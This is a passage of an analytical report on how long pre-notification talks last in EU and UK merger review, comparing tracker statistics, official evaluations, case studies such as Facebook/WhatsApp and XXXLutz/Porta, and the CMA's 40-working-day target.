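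Earlier editions of the tracker show the totals over time. Dechert's *DAMITT Q3 2021* (2021) and *DAMITT Q3 2023* (2023) each cover the first nine months of their year, and the 2025 review has the figures for 2024. The last row comes from Dechert's *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026), which also gives the average for 2011 to 2016.

| Period | Phase I with remedies, months | Phase II, months |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–2016 | 7.3 | n/a |
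| January–September 2021 | 9.2 | 17.9 |
| January–September 2023 | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| 2024 | 11.2 | 22.5 |
| 2025 | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| April–June 2026 | 7.8 | No decisions |

The Phase I column is the best evidence that time before filing has kept growing since Cook's study. The legal limit for these cases stayed at 35 working days throughout, so the formal stage can't account for much of the increase from 7.3 months to 11.9. If each review used the full 35 days, the time before filing rose from about 5.7 months to about 10.

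Companies can extend the formal stage of Phase I by withdrawing a notification and filing it again, which restarts the deadline. Lawyers call this pull-and-refile. Dechert reported that the practice returned in 2023, so some of that year's 12.5 months may have fallen after the first filing. Dechert reported only one instance in 2025, too few to explain the average.

Dechert's *DAMITT Q2 2025* (2025) put the average for the first six months of 2025 at 12.1, so the high figure for the year also doesn't depend on a few slow decisions late in the year.

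The Phase II column is much less reliable, because a single case can change the average by months. The Commission concluded five Phase II investigations in 2024, and one, Korean Air's takeover of its rival Asiana, took 39.5 months. Dechert pointed out that without that case, the average falls from 22.5 months to 18.2. The 2025 average covers two mergers that needed no remedies. Negotiating remedies usually takes time, so the drop to 15.5 months may reflect which mergers the Commission happened to finish that year.

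Still, the two cases in 2025 took exactly twice as long before filing as Cook's Phase II cases from 2011 to 2016, and almost the same time after it. Cook's cases took 127 days (about 4.2 months) before filing and 210 days (about 6.9 months) after it. Two mergers can't establish a trend, and Cook left out gaps above 300 days. But long waits before filing had also appeared in late 2021, when seven pending Phase II investigations had averaged more than 10 months from announcement to filing, according to Dechert, the highest average in the tracker up to then.

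### The two quick cases of spring 2026

Between April and June 2026 the Commission cleared two mergers with remedies in Phase I, each about 7.8 months after it was announced. In the first, the investment company Carlyle bought the coatings business of the chemicals group BASF. Carlyle already owned one of the world's two suppliers of an aircraft sealant that BASF Coatings needed to buy. The Commission feared that competitors of BASF Coatings could lose access to the sealant, and Carlyle agreed to sell the sealant business, including a factory in Germany. In the second, the building-materials group Holcim bought Xella. Both were leading suppliers of concrete blocks in Romania, and Holcim agreed to sell a plant there.

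Dechert wrote that the companies filed in April 2026, "roughly five months" after signing in October 2025, but October to April is closer to six months. Six months also fits the total better, because a Phase I review with remedies takes up to 1.6 months, which leaves about 6.2 months before filing.

Each problem was simple to solve because the company could sell one business or one plant. The Commission also let both companies close the main deal before finding an approved buyer. Dechert's lawyers warned against treating the two cases as a new norm, and still advised companies expecting a Phase I clearance with remedies to plan for 11 to 12 months. Their caution seems right because these two cases are the whole sample for the first half of the year. Dechert's *DAMITT Q1 2026* (2026) reports no Phase I remedy decisions in the first quarter.

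Even in these quick reviews, about four-fifths of the time passed before filing. When a case with remedies goes faster, nearly all the time has to be cut from the informal stage, because the formal review takes only 35 working days and can't be shortened much.

### How much of the time is off the clock

The table below shows what share of the time from announcement to decision falls before filing. For simplified mergers, it also includes a European Commission figure that is not comparable with the rest because it is measured from the first draft of the notification. Cook did not report formal review times for Phase I, so the two rows for 2016 are based on assumed times of 25 working days for normal cases and 16 for simplified ones.

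| Group | Before filing | After filing | Share before filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified, 2016 (Cook) | 65 days | About 22 days | 75% |
| Simplified, recent years to 2020, from first draft (European Commission) | 18–19 working days | About 16 working days | 54% |
| Normal Phase I, 2016 (Cook) | 112 days | About 35 days | 76% |
| Phase I with remedies, 2025 (Dechert) | About 10 months | About 1.9 months | 84% |
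| Phase I with remedies, spring 2026 (Dechert) | About 6.2 months | About 1.6 months | 79% |
| Phase II, 2011–2016 (Cook) | 127 days | 210 days | 38% |
| Phase II, 2025 (Dechert) | 8.4 months | 7.1 months | 54% |

In every group except Cook's Phase II cases, more than half of the time falls before filing. The percentages for Phase I are high partly because the formal stage is so short. A simplified merger that spends 75% of its time in pre-notification waits only about two months before filing. Phase II cases wait much longer, even though the wait is a smaller share of their total time.

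According to Dechert, the Commission suspended its deadline in both Phase II investigations that ended in 2025. The share of time with no deadline running in those two cases was therefore somewhat higher than the 54% that came before filing. But the 54% overstates how much time officials spent on review before filing, because it includes time when lawyers were drafting and no official was reviewing anything.

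These measures all end at the Commission's decision, but some companies must wait longer to close their deal. When companies promise to sell a business, the Commission sometimes requires them to find an approved buyer before they close the main deal. Dechert found that in Phase I cases from 2019 to 2025 with this condition, the Commission approved the buyer an average of 5.3 months after clearance. Like pre-notification, this wait falls outside the statutory clock, though for a different reason.

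### Which mergers these figures describe

The tracker covers very few mergers, chosen because they were difficult. Companies made 384 filings in 2025, and the tracker's 11 cases were about 3% of the year's outcomes. The Commission concluded nearly 90% of its cases through the simplified procedure. A ten-month wait before filing would therefore be very unusual for a typical merger, although it is close to the average for one that the Commission thinks might harm competition.

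Mergers cleared in Phase I without remedies under the normal procedure fall between these extremes. There were perhaps 25 to 30 of them in 2025. They matter to the argument about incentives because the Commission looks closely at them and finds no problem it needs to fix. Dechert's tracker leaves them out, and Cook's average of 112 days for normal cases is ten years old. That average also includes the few normal cases with remedies, which probably raise it.

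Cook and the lawyers at Dechert work for firms that advise merging companies, and their clients would benefit from shorter reviews. They could not easily bias the averages much, since anyone can look up when a merger was announced and filed. They have more freedom in choosing what to measure and how to describe it. Both of Cook's mistaken comparisons made the problem look worse. Dechert noted that only a minority of mergers face a significant investigation and warned that its samples were small.

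### The Commission's own measurements

The European Commission knows when each draft arrived, so it does not need to rely on announcement dates. Its 2021 evaluation measured pre-notification from the first draft of the Form CO or Short Form CO to the formal filing. In simplified cases, this period averaged 20 to 22 working days in 2013 and earlier years, then fell to about 18 or 19 and stayed there.

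Eighteen or 19 working days is less than four weeks, while Cook's average for simplified mergers in 2016 was 65 calendar days, more than nine weeks. Both figures can be right. If the two sets of mergers were similar, companies spent more than five weeks between announcing a simple merger and sending the first draft, and then less than four weeks exchanging drafts and questions. Part of the difference comes from the samples, because Cook excluded the shortest gaps while the Commission included mergers that companies filed without prior talks.

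Cook's numbers are more useful to companies, which care about the whole wait. The Commission's figure is closer to how much review work officials do before the deadline starts running, and for simple mergers they do less than Cook's numbers suggest. The Commission's figure probably leaves out a little real contact, because the case team may receive a briefing paper or hold a call before the first draft arrives.

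The averages from first draft to filing cover only simplified cases, where the least is at stake. Another estimate in the evaluation gives a rough figure for normal cases. The European Commission calculated that from 2013 to 2019, pre-notification and formal review together took over 25 working days less in simplified cases than in normal ones. Simplified cases took about 35 working days in all, so normal cases must have averaged at least 60. Subtracting 25 for Phase I leaves at least 35 working days, or about seven weeks, between first draft and filing. This assumes that the normal cases all ended in Phase I; if some went to Phase II, the time before filing could be shorter.

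The evaluation found that simplified mergers between competitors took about as long in pre-notification as those between companies with no connection, which complicates the picture of officials assessing competition early. The European Commission inferred that in simplified cases, the difficulty of the competition questions does not usually determine how long the talks last. In its experience, many of the longer talks concerned whether it had authority to review the deal, for example because it was unclear whether a joint venture was independent enough to fall under the Merger Regulation.

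The evaluation also shows that the official statistics capture little of the informal stage. From 2014 to 2020 the Commission moved 22 mergers from the simplified to the normal procedure after filing, about 1% of simplified notifications. None of them ended in an intervention. The Commission believed that more mergers changed procedure during pre-notification, several a year, but could not give an exact number from its internal case statistics. The decision to examine a merger more closely can affect how long the companies wait and how much information they must provide, but there is no public count of how often the Commission makes it before filing.

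### What the simplification packages changed

The Commission tried to shorten the talks in 2013 by asking for less information and letting more mergers use the simplified procedure. The changes took effect in January 2014. In March 2015 Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, said that pre-notification had become shorter in both normal and simplified cases. Cook quoted the speech and compared it with his own data, in which the averages for both procedures were higher in 2014 than in 2010. But he had no figures for 2011 to 2013, so he could not say whether the changes had brought the averages down from a higher level in those years.

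The Commission's records support Vestager's claim for simplified cases. The average pre-notification period fell by a modest two or three working days, even though the procedure now included somewhat harder mergers, which should have raised the average.

The 2013 package also invited companies whose activities neither overlapped nor connected to file without any talks. The European Commission reported more simplified cases with pre-notification of five working days or less, or none at all, from 2014 onwards. There were 23 such cases in 2013, 48 in 2014, 23 in 2016, 44 in 2019 and 13 in 2020. But the number of simplified mergers was growing too, and the share with such short talks or none went from about 13% in 2013 to 24% in 2014, then 9% in 2016 and 15% in 2019. After 2014, companies were about as likely to go through long talks as before the package. Cook reported that case teams often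 still preferred to see a draft.

The Commission later claimed more for the 2013 package than its own evidence supported. In a policy brief by Sanchez Carrillo and colleagues, the European Commission (2023) credited the package with "46% fewer questions" for companies and a saving of at least 25 working days per simplified case. Both numbers come from the 2021 evaluation, where they compare simplified cases with normal ones. The short form has 25 questions and the full form has 46. Simple mergers would finish sooner than complicated ones under almost any rules, and companies had been using a short form for years before 2013. The direct before-and-after figure is the fall of two or three days. The package helped mergers that newly qualified for the simplified procedure, but how much time each saved is unknown.

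According to a related estimate, the reform saved the Commission more than 5,500 working days of staff time from 2014 to 2020. This figure does not measure how long any company waited.

The evaluation also reported that the average length of merger proceedings fell from about 24 working days in 2013 to 21 in 2019. These figures can only cover the time after filing, since 21 working days would barely cover pre-notification in a simplified case. The decline is also weak evidence that either procedure got faster, because simplified decisions arrive earlier than normal ones, so a larger share of simplified cases lowers the average.

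The 2023 package went further in the same direction, but the Commission's averages for pre-notification predate it, so they can't show whether talks became shorter. The share of mergers using the simplified procedure rose from 76% of notifications in 2020 to about 90% of cases in 2025. If each merger that moved to that procedure saved 25 working days, a rise of 14 percentage points would cut the average over all mergers by about 3.5 working days. The actual saving was probably smaller, because the mergers that moved were likely to be the easiest of those under the normal procedure.

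Companies with borderline cases may see no benefit. *The 2023 EU Merger Simplification Package*, a practitioners' post from Wolters Kluwer, argued that companies would still struggle to tell whether such a merger qualified, and would lose time if the Commission chose the normal procedure.

Neither package did much to shorten the longest waits. In Dechert's figures, Phase I cases with remedies took longer in 2024 and 2025 than in 2021, before the second package. Simplification was aimed at mergers that need no remedies, so this isn't evidence that it failed. It could have freed officials to spend more time on difficult cases, which was one of its purposes.

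### What an audit of legal deadlines can measure

For *The Commission's EU merger control and antitrust proceedings* (2020), the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, examined the files of 13 mergers, which it chose using risk criteria from about 2,500 notified between 2010 and 2017. It concluded that the Commission had on the whole made good use of its powers. It also found that the Commission lacked suitable data for judging its own performance and reported mostly on its activities rather than their effects.

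Checking whether the Commission met its legal deadlines in a sample like this is a weak test of how fast merger review is. A merger is deemed cleared if the Commission misses the deadline, and the Commission can lawfully gain time before and after filing, so it would be unsurprising if it met the deadline in all 13 cases.

The test of legal deadlines also doesn't account for workload. The auditors noted that the number of mergers under EU review had grown by about 40% in ten years, while DG Competition's staff stayed about the same size. If officials were struggling to keep up, the delay could appear before filing, when no legal deadline applies. To detect this delay, an auditor would need the date of the first contact or first draft in each case. The Commission evidently keeps the draft dates, since it used them for its 2021 evaluation. Without such dates, even a review as long as Korean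 Air's 39.5 months could pass the test.

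## What happens in the talks: individual mergers and participants' accounts

Timing data show how long companies waited before filing, but not what they settled with officials in the meantime. The talks are confidential, so outsiders rely on the dates of individual mergers, the few documents published around them, and accounts by people with an interest in the outcome. Four mergers give an idea of how much outsiders can learn from this evidence.

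| Merger | Announced | Filed | Time before filing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook/WhatsApp | 19 February 2014 | 29 August 2014 | 191 days | Cleared in Phase I without conditions, 3 October 2014 |
| Holcim/Lafarge | 7 April 2014 | 28 October 2014 | 204 days | Cleared in Phase I with remedies, 15 December 2014 |
| Omnicom/Interpublic | December 2024 | October 2025 | About 10 months | Cleared in Phase I without conditions, late 2025 |
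| XXXLutz/Porta | 7 January 2025 | 7 September 2026 | 608 days | In Phase II, with a deadline of 25 February 2027 |

### Facebook and WhatsApp

Facebook agreed to buy the messaging service WhatsApp for $19 billion in February 2014. Cook listed the deal among complex mergers that the Commission cleared in Phase I after very long pre-notification talks. But for much of the 191 days, the Commission had no power to review the deal because WhatsApp had too little turnover to meet the EU thresholds. Three national authorities would have reviewed it instead, according to Bird & Bird's *Automatic linking of Facebook and WhatsApp accounts*, so Facebook asked for a single review by the Commission.

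Facebook made that request in May 2014, according to the European Commission's 2021 evaluation. Member states then had 15 working days to object. The Commission therefore had the case for roughly 10 to 14 weeks before Facebook filed, or about half of the 191 days at most. The two sides may have talked informally before May, but the dates can't show that.

Outsiders learned little from the filing. The public summary, which Facebook wrote and which appears in the European Commission's *M.7217*, is about 120 words long. It lists the companies' messaging services and the phones they ran on, but doesn't mention advertising, user data, or whether Facebook might link the accounts of the two services.

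On 4 September the Commission invited comments on Facebook's acquisition of WhatsApp within 10 days, in a notice published in Polish as *Zgłoszenie zamiaru koncentracji* (2014). Pinsent Masons' *EU competition regulator asks rivals for views on Facebook deal* says that the technology news site The Register reported details of a questionnaire to competitors, but that the Commission would not confirm the report. By 26 September a source had told The Wall Street Journal that the Commission was unconcerned, according to Smith's *E.U. set to approve Facebook's acquisition of WhatsApp* (2014).

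The Commission cleared the deal on 3 October, the last day of Phase I. It found that Facebook Messenger and WhatsApp were not close competitors and that consumers would still have a wide choice of messaging apps, according to the European Commission's *Mergers* (2014). It also said much of the user data valuable to advertisers would remain outside Facebook's exclusive control, AFP reported in *EU clears Facebook's $19 bn buyout of WhatsApp* (2014).

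How easily Facebook could combine its network of users with WhatsApp's was an important question still open after filing. Third parties told the Commission it would be fairly easy. Facebook wrote in its notification that matching the accounts would be technically very difficult, and repeated this in answer to a specific question, according to Mondaq's *Commission fines Facebook 110 million for providing misleading information in WhatsApp review*. The Commission sent that question on 18 September, the 14th working day of Phase I, and Facebook replied five days later.

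In August 2016 WhatsApp changed its terms to allow its users' phone numbers to be linked with Facebook accounts. The European Commission (2017) then fined Facebook €110 million for giving incorrect or misleading information. A committee of national authorities agreed that Facebook had done so "at least negligently" (*Opinion of the Advisory Committee on Mergers*, 2017). Facebook replied that the errors were unintentional and that the Commission had confirmed they did not affect the outcome of the merger review.

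Pre-notification had therefore not settled the question of linked accounts. The Commission's request came within days of the mid-September deadline for comments, so outsiders may have prompted it, though the dates alone don't prove this. The fine was for statements in the filed form and in a formal reply. Facebook may have said the same things in its drafts over the summer, but nobody outside the talks can check.

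### Holcim and Lafarge

Holcim of Switzerland and Lafarge of France were two of the world's largest cement makers. Cement is heavy and costly to transport, so producers compete mostly within a region. A merger of two international groups can therefore raise a separate problem in each region where both have plants. The Commission cleared the merger in less than the full 35 working days, on condition that the companies sell some of their businesses.

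The companies had prepared much of that solution in advance. In July 2014, more than three months before filing, they published a list of operations they proposed to sell, including businesses in several European countries.

An outsider could therefore see during pre-notification what the companies were willing to give up, but could not tell from the list whether officials had asked for those sales or thought them sufficient. The companies may have settled the remedies with the case team over the summer, or guessed well and adjusted their offer after filing. Either way, of the four mergers, this one best fits the idea that companies use the time before filing to work on remedies.

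### Omnicom and Interpublic

The American advertising group Omnicom announced its purchase of its rival Interpublic in December 2024. *A window into the latest EU and UK antitrust M&A activity* (2026), by the law firm McDermott, dates the EU filing to October 2024. That must be a slip for October 2025, because the paper also puts the filing 10 months after the announcement and treats the clearance as news from the last quarter of 2025.

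The Commission cleared the deal in Phase I without conditions. It found that WPP, Publicis and other advertising groups would still compete with the merged company, and that clients could switch agencies at fairly low cost. McDermott's lawyers wrote that the Commission had examined thousands of documents, possibly hundreds of thousands, in each of two large reviews that ended that quarter, including this one.

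They concluded that companies with complicated deals need to spend a long time in pre-notification. But they also reported that Omnicom and Interpublic filed only after several other jurisdictions had approved the deal. The companies may have spent the ten months answering the Commission's questions, or they may have had little reason to hurry in Brussels while other approvals were pending, or both. An outsider could follow the approvals elsewhere but not the talks in Brussels.

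The second of those reviews covered the food company Mars's purchase of the snack maker Kellanova. The Commission also cleared this deal without conditions, but only after a Phase II investigation and almost 16 months after the announcement.

### XXXLutz and Porta

The Austrian furniture retailer XXXLutz announced in January 2025 that it would buy Porta, a German rival with about 140 shops. Eighteen months later it had still not filed. On 10 July 2026 the European Commission opened an inquiry into whether the companies had begun to carry out the merger without clearance, which lawyers call gun jumping. *Commission opens formal investigation into possible gun jumping in XXXLutz's acquisition* gives only a "preliminary view" that the deal was large enough to need EU approval. That may be ordinary legal caution, or the talks may have covered whether the Commission had authority over the deal.

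In August even specialist lawyers at McGuireWoods could say only that the companies "may still be in pre-filing discussions".

That month, XXXLutz said it had to collect very detailed market data from several hundred locations, had nearly finished, and would file by the end of August (Moechel 2026, *Porta-Übernahme*). Local data would matter in this merger because shoppers usually compare furniture shops within driving distance. Its explanation doesn't cover when the Commission asked for the data or how often the request changed. XXXLutz filed on 7 September, 608 days after the announcement.

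The gun-jumping inquiry produced more public information than the merger talks had. Moechel reported that the Commission was questioning dozens of furniture makers about whether XXXLutz and Porta had negotiated prices together since January 2025. Porta's buyers had allegedly joined negotiations held by Giga International, the XXXLutz purchasing association, although Porta could become a member only after clearance. Both companies deny the allegations. XXXLutz says its meetings with Porta's managers and staff representatives in January 2025 were only introductions. If the Commission finds a breach, it could fine XXXLutz up to about €640 million, a tenth of the group turnover Moechel reports.

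Despite the long wait before filing, the Commission opened an in-depth (Phase II) investigation in October, five weeks after the filing, according to The Brussels Times' *EU investigates furniture industry merger in Central Europe* (2026). It fears higher prices and less choice for shoppers in Germany, Czechia and Slovakia. It is also examining whether furniture makers would lose one of their few large alternative customers if Porta began buying through Giga. If the Commission decides on the last day of the basic Phase II period, the whole process will have taken 779 days, 78% of them before filing.

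Moechel reported that Porta had to leave its previous purchasing association, Begros, at the end of 2025. That was more than eight months before the companies filed. The standstill obligation doesn't stop the market from changing after a deal is announced, and the longer the period before filing, the more the market may have changed by the time the formal review begins.

### Did long talks replace Phase II?

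Cook named five mergers or groups of related deals that companies filed 191 to 220 days after announcing them and the Commission decided in Phase I. They were Facebook/WhatsApp, Holcim/Lafarge, an exchange of businesses between the drug makers GSK and Novartis, a merger of the banana companies Chiquita and Fyffes, and a joint venture between Airbus and the engine maker Safran. Cook thought such complex cases would once have been clear candidates for Phase II. He suggested that the companies had in effect replaced the in-depth investigation with longer pre-notification, but called this only "one possibility", since he didn't know their strategies or what they had discussed with officials.

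His five examples are not enough to settle the matter. The Commission made all five decisions between 3 October 2014 and 28 January 2015, so they may reflect the practice of one period. He also chose only mergers that finished in Phase I. A fair test would include mergers that went to Phase II despite long talks, as XXXLutz/Porta did, and similar mergers with short talks. There may be hardly any with short talks, because companies with difficult cases rarely file early.

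The Commission's high clearance rate also makes it hard to tell whether the talks affect outcomes. In 2017 Cook put unconditional Phase I clearances at well over 90% of notified mergers. Most mergers are cleared however the companies behave, so a clearance after early talks is weak evidence for the claim in McDermott's heading, "Early and close engagement with the Commission results in clearances". Facebook might have received the same decision after much shorter talks. The talks are more likely to have mattered for Holcim and Lafarge, whose merger needed remedies that they had worked on early, but nobody can observe what would have happened if they had filed earlier.

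Individual mergers can still disprove some general claims. XXXLutz/Porta shows that a very long wait before filing doesn't guarantee a quick review afterwards, and the WhatsApp case shows that a long wait isn't always caused by the Commission.

### What companies and their lawyers want changed

The European Round Table for Industry (ERT), which represents many of Europe's largest companies, set out their complaints in an expert paper, *EU Merger Control* (2021). ERT still called pre-notification talks a positive part of the system, especially in complex cases, because they reveal problems while both sides have time to deal with them. It accepted that three or four months of talks could be necessary and helpful in such cases.

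ERT complains that simpler cases often take as long. It says officials use pre-notification to ask questions they could deal with after filing, and to examine every possible market even where a problem is unlikely. The simplified procedure loses much of its benefit if a company must first satisfy the case team about its Short Form CO. ERT's members said this form often took as much time and effort to prepare as the full one.

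Some of the delays they described, such as those caused by consultation between Commission departments, have little to do with the evidence. Some members also said officials commonly pressed companies not to file in July, August or December, because other firms were slow to answer questionnaires during the holidays. A company whose draft is ready at the end of June could be delayed by two months this way, even if it receives no new questions.

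ERT proposed several changes:

- In straightforward cases, the case team and the companies should agree on the scope of the talks and a non-binding timetable at the outset. Many case teams already did this.
- The Commission should consider dropping pre-notification altogether in simplified cases.
- Officials should concentrate on markets where they see a real competition issue.
- They should contact third parties before filing in all but the simplest cases, so that the companies learn earlier where the review is heading.

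The first three would shorten or narrow the talks, but the fourth would move more of the review into pre-notification. ERT evidently cares more about knowing where a case stands than about keeping the work within the legal deadline.

Cook was more concerned about what happens when a company and a case team disagree. He wrote that companies had "virtually no recourse" against unfair requests for information. He wanted a quick procedure for settling such disputes, perhaps run by the Hearing Officer, the Commission's legal service or its mergers policy unit. He also asked officials to name the problem they had in mind and say what evidence would resolve it, instead of demanding all of a company's documents and data. He would have shortened or dropped the talks for simple mergers, because officials who don't have to write a reasoned decision have time to fix a defective form after filing. If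 time ran out, the company could withdraw the notification and file again.

Cook quoted the Court of Justice as saying that the Merger Regulation limits the length of proceedings for the sake of legal certainty. He questioned whether deadlines could still serve that purpose when they covered only a quarter to a third of the time companies wait.

Cook's own example suggests that a long process can still be predictable. When the can maker Ball announced its purchase of Rexam in February 2015, the companies forecast approvals in the first half of 2016, and they closed the deal on 30 June 2016. Large companies with experienced lawyers can plan for a wait of more than a year, although they still have to keep the deal together and pay for the delay.

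Neither Cook nor ERT counted how many requests were excessive. ERT reported its members' experiences, often with phrases such as "in several cases", and Cook drew on his clients' cases. Their accounts are good evidence that companies find the requests burdensome and rarely win an argument about them, but weaker evidence that the requests are unnecessary, because only the officials know what they did with the answers.

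### The Commission's case for talking early

The Commission has long maintained that early talks help both sides by reducing the information companies must file and preventing incomplete notifications. On the companies' side, ERT agrees about complex cases. The two disagree mostly about how far the same treatment should extend to simple cases.

In a recent case, Airbus and Air France set up a joint venture to maintain components of the A350 airliner, and raised its expected efficiencies with the European Commission early, on a no-prejudice basis. According to the Commission, officials found it plausible that pooling spare parts and combining the companies' locations would benefit customers, but could not verify this during Phase I. They cleared the venture anyway because it raised no competition problem. The early start let them form a first view of the efficiencies, but evidently not finish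 assessing them.

Officials also have a reason to ask for more than companies think relevant. ERT wanted companies to be able to remove irrelevant material before handing over internal documents, but a case team that lets companies decide what is relevant has less chance of catching incorrect or misleading information. In the WhatsApp review, the Commission received a misleading answer to a question it had asked directly. According to the European Commission, it has since fined the building-materials company Kingspan €40 million for giving incorrect and misleading information in a 2021 review, and told the investment firm KKR of its preliminary view that KKR did the same in 2024.

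This argument supports asking for documents, but it doesn't explain why officials should ask before the company files. The Commission could fine Facebook because the misleading statements were in a notification and a formal reply. Officials have more time if they ask during voluntary talks, but the company is under more pressure to answer accurately when the request is formal.

The Commission, like the companies, has an interest in the matter, because the talks give its officials more time. Its claim that talks prevent incomplete filings would be easy to test by comparing, in its own records, how often it rejects notifications after long talks, short talks and no talks. The comparison would need to separate simple mergers from difficult ones.

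### Competitors and suppliers

Other firms in the market are usually best placed to contradict the merging companies, but most of them are formally invited to comment only after the merger is filed. In the WhatsApp case, they had 10 days to respond to the notice, while Facebook had already had more than six months since the announcement to prepare its arguments.

Telefónica, the Spanish telecoms group, later objected in its paper *Facebook/Whatsapp* that the Commission had not examined the merger closely enough. It wrote that it and many others thought a Phase II investigation would have been best. It argued that messaging apps were replacing social networks, as users moved their chats and photos from Facebook to WhatsApp, so the two companies might be closer competitors than the Commission believed. Telefónica had an interest in the outcome, because free messaging apps take business from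 phone companies' text messages. A lack of time may have contributed to the problem it described, because officials received the contradictory claims about linked accounts with only a few weeks of Phase I left.

In 2025, long before any formal notice, German furniture industry associations called XXXLutz's planned takeover of Porta "dramatic" news and warned that it would further concentrate an already concentrated retail market, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission prüft Porta-Übernahme durch XXXLutz* (2026). The merger did not reach the formal comment stage until September 2026. The questionnaire that furniture makers received that summer was about suspected gun jumping, not whether the merger would harm them.

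The Phase II investigation still covers their concerns about both retail competition and the position of suppliers, and officials may have heard from the industry privately well before the companies filed. The case therefore doesn't show that the Commission ignored outsiders during pre-notification, but for 20 months they had to object to the merger without an official account of what the companies were proposing or which markets officials were examining.

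The earlier contact that ERT proposes would involve some outsiders sooner, but it would also take up their time. ERT's members, who receive the Commission's questionnaires about other companies' mergers, complained that these often have as many as 200 questions, are full of jargon and leave too little time to reply. They would prefer a phone call, with notes they could check. Before the companies file, though, the Commission would choose whom to call, so a small supplier or consumer group that officials had not thought of would still have to wait for the public notice.

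## What happened when the UK set a time target for pre-notification

Britain has tried something close to the agreed timetables that European companies want from the Commission. In June 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers in the UK, set itself a target of finishing pre-notification within 40 working days. The following spring it reported meeting the target in every case where it applied. But the CMA decides when the 40 days begin, and lawyers had warned that some of the waiting would move to an earlier stage.

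### Long talks in a voluntary system

Companies don't have to notify a merger in the UK, and they can generally close it without clearance. Chambers suggests that "ignore at your own risk" describes the system better than "voluntary". The CMA looks for mergers that nobody has told it about, and can investigate one for up to four months after the deal closes or becomes public, whichever is later. If the deal has already closed, the buyer must keep the businesses separate during the investigation and may have to sell what it bought. Companies with a risky merger therefore usually approach the CMA before closing.

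They can do this in two ways. One is to send a short briefing paper arguing that the merger raises no problem. If the CMA replies that it has no further questions, many companies close the deal, although the reply isn't binding. The other is to seek a binding decision by submitting a draft of the formal filing, called a Merger Notice, and going through pre-notification and then a Phase I review of up to 40 working days. As Weil (2025) pointed out, the most straightforward mergers never undergo formal review, so the British averages cover a more difficult group of mergers than the EU averages, which include many simple ones.

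The CMA has more control over the start of the legal deadline than the Commission does. A complete EU notification takes effect on the day it arrives. In the UK, the Phase I deadline starts only after the CMA confirms that the notice is complete, typically within five working days and at most ten.

O'Carroll, the CMA's senior director for mergers, set out the agency's figures for the past decade in *UK merger control* (2026). The table gives averages in working days for years ending in March, and the total is the sum of the two averages.

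| Year | Pre-notification | Phase I | Total | Phase I decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015/16 | 34 | 34 | 68 | 62 |
| 2017/18 | 28 | 34 | 62 | 63 |
| 2019/20 | 37 | 37 | 74 | 62 |
| 2020/21 | 57 | 35 | 92 | 38 |
| 2022/23 | 71 | 38 | 109 | 43 |
| 2023/24 | 65 | 38 | 103 | 54 |
| 2024/25 | 71 | 36 | 107 | 41 |
| 2025/26 | 57 | 29 | 86 | 32 |

Pre-notification talks more than doubled in length between 2015/16 and 2024/25, while Phase I, which has a legal time limit, hardly changed. This fits the incentive argument, except that long talks evidently don't require a ban on closing before clearance, and the risk of closing early is apparently enough.

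Most of the increase came in 2020/21. That was the first year of the pandemic, and also the year the UK left the EU's merger system and had to start reviewing large international deals itself. Either could have lengthened the talks, but the averages don't show how much each contributed.

### How the 40-day target works

The CMA (2025) announced the target in February 2025, when it reported that pre-notification took 65 working days on average. The target applies to draft notices that the CMA received on or after 20 June 2025. It is a performance indicator, not a legal deadline, so if the CMA misses it, the merger is not deemed cleared and the company gains no new right.

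The 40 days begin once the company has submitted a draft that the case team considers sufficient. According to the CMA, the draft must include:

- an initial answer to every applicable question, covering every market where the companies compete or one could supply the other;
- all the supporting documents that the form asks for, including internal ones;
- contact details for customers, competitors and other relevant third parties;
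- normally, consent for the CMA to announce the case and contact those third parties.

The company's business staff then explain their industry to the case team at a meeting called a teach-in. The case team holds a call about every 20 working days to update the company on its current concerns and what third parties have said. Pre-notification ends when the CMA starts the formal review.

The CMA now usually publishes a page about the case and invites comments near the start of pre-notification. Before the change, it generally waited until the formal review, according to Macfarlanes' *CMA follows through on "4Ps" promises with proposed amendments to mergers guidance* (2025). Outsiders still can't read the drafts or the case team's questions, but they know the talks are under way and can object before the legal deadline starts. However, the law firm Freshfields told the CMA that the publicity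 would strongly discourage companies from approaching it early. Companies can ask for secrecy, but the CMA expects to grant it only in exceptional cases.

Companies can opt out of the target, for example to keep the British review in step with a foreign one or to allow more time for remedies. The CMA can also set the target aside if the companies' conduct makes efficient progress impossible, such as when they repeatedly miss deadlines or leave out important information. Neither kind of case counts towards the CMA's success rate.

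### The first year's results

In the cases under the target, pre-notification averaged 39 working days, and none took more than 40. Companies opted out in two cases. The CMA stopped applying the target in a third case after learning on working day 37 that a large batch of internal documents was still to come.

O'Carroll compared the 39 days with the previous year's average of 71, but the earlier average included all the CMA's cases and the 39 days leave out the three exceptions, which were probably among the slowest. The CMA may also have changed when it starts counting. Freshfields wrote that companies now had to supply much more material than they had previously needed to begin meaningful talks. If the CMA used to count from a thinner first draft, part of the fall comes from starting the count later. O'Carroll didn't say how the CMA had defined the start in earlier years.

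The average of 57 days for 2025/26 covers cases inside and outside the target, including those that began before June 2025. In *The year in UK mergers* (2026), Macfarlanes expects the average to fall further as those older cases drop out.

O'Carroll did not say how many cases were under the target, but the averages allow a rough estimate. Suppose the 57-day average covers the year's 32 Phase I decisions, and the cases outside the target averaged 71 days, as in the year before. Cases under the target averaged 39 days, so if p is their share of the total, then 39p + 71(1 − p) = 57, and p is about 44%, or 14 cases. The estimate falls to 10 cases if the other cases averaged 65 days, and rises to 18 if they averaged 80.

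If the three exceptions all took more than 40 days, the CMA would have finished 14 of 17 eligible cases in time, or about 82%. That would still be a good result. But the CMA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) lists "100%" among its headline figures and mentions only in a later table that this excludes cases where the companies agreed a different timescale.

The average is also very close to the limit. If no case took more than 40 days and the average was 39, at most 15% can have taken 30 days or fewer, even allowing for rounding. Case teams seem to have treated the target as a schedule, so a merger that could have been ready on day 25 probably gained little from it. In 2015/16, when there was no target, the average was 34 days.

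Companies rarely asked for more time, opting out of the target in only two cases. If they generally wanted long talks to avoid an in-depth investigation, more of them might have opted out. This is weak evidence of what companies would choose if they controlled the timing, because there were few cases, the CMA discourages late requests to opt out, and it starts the formal review once it has enough information, whether or not a company has opted out.

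### An earlier stage with no clock

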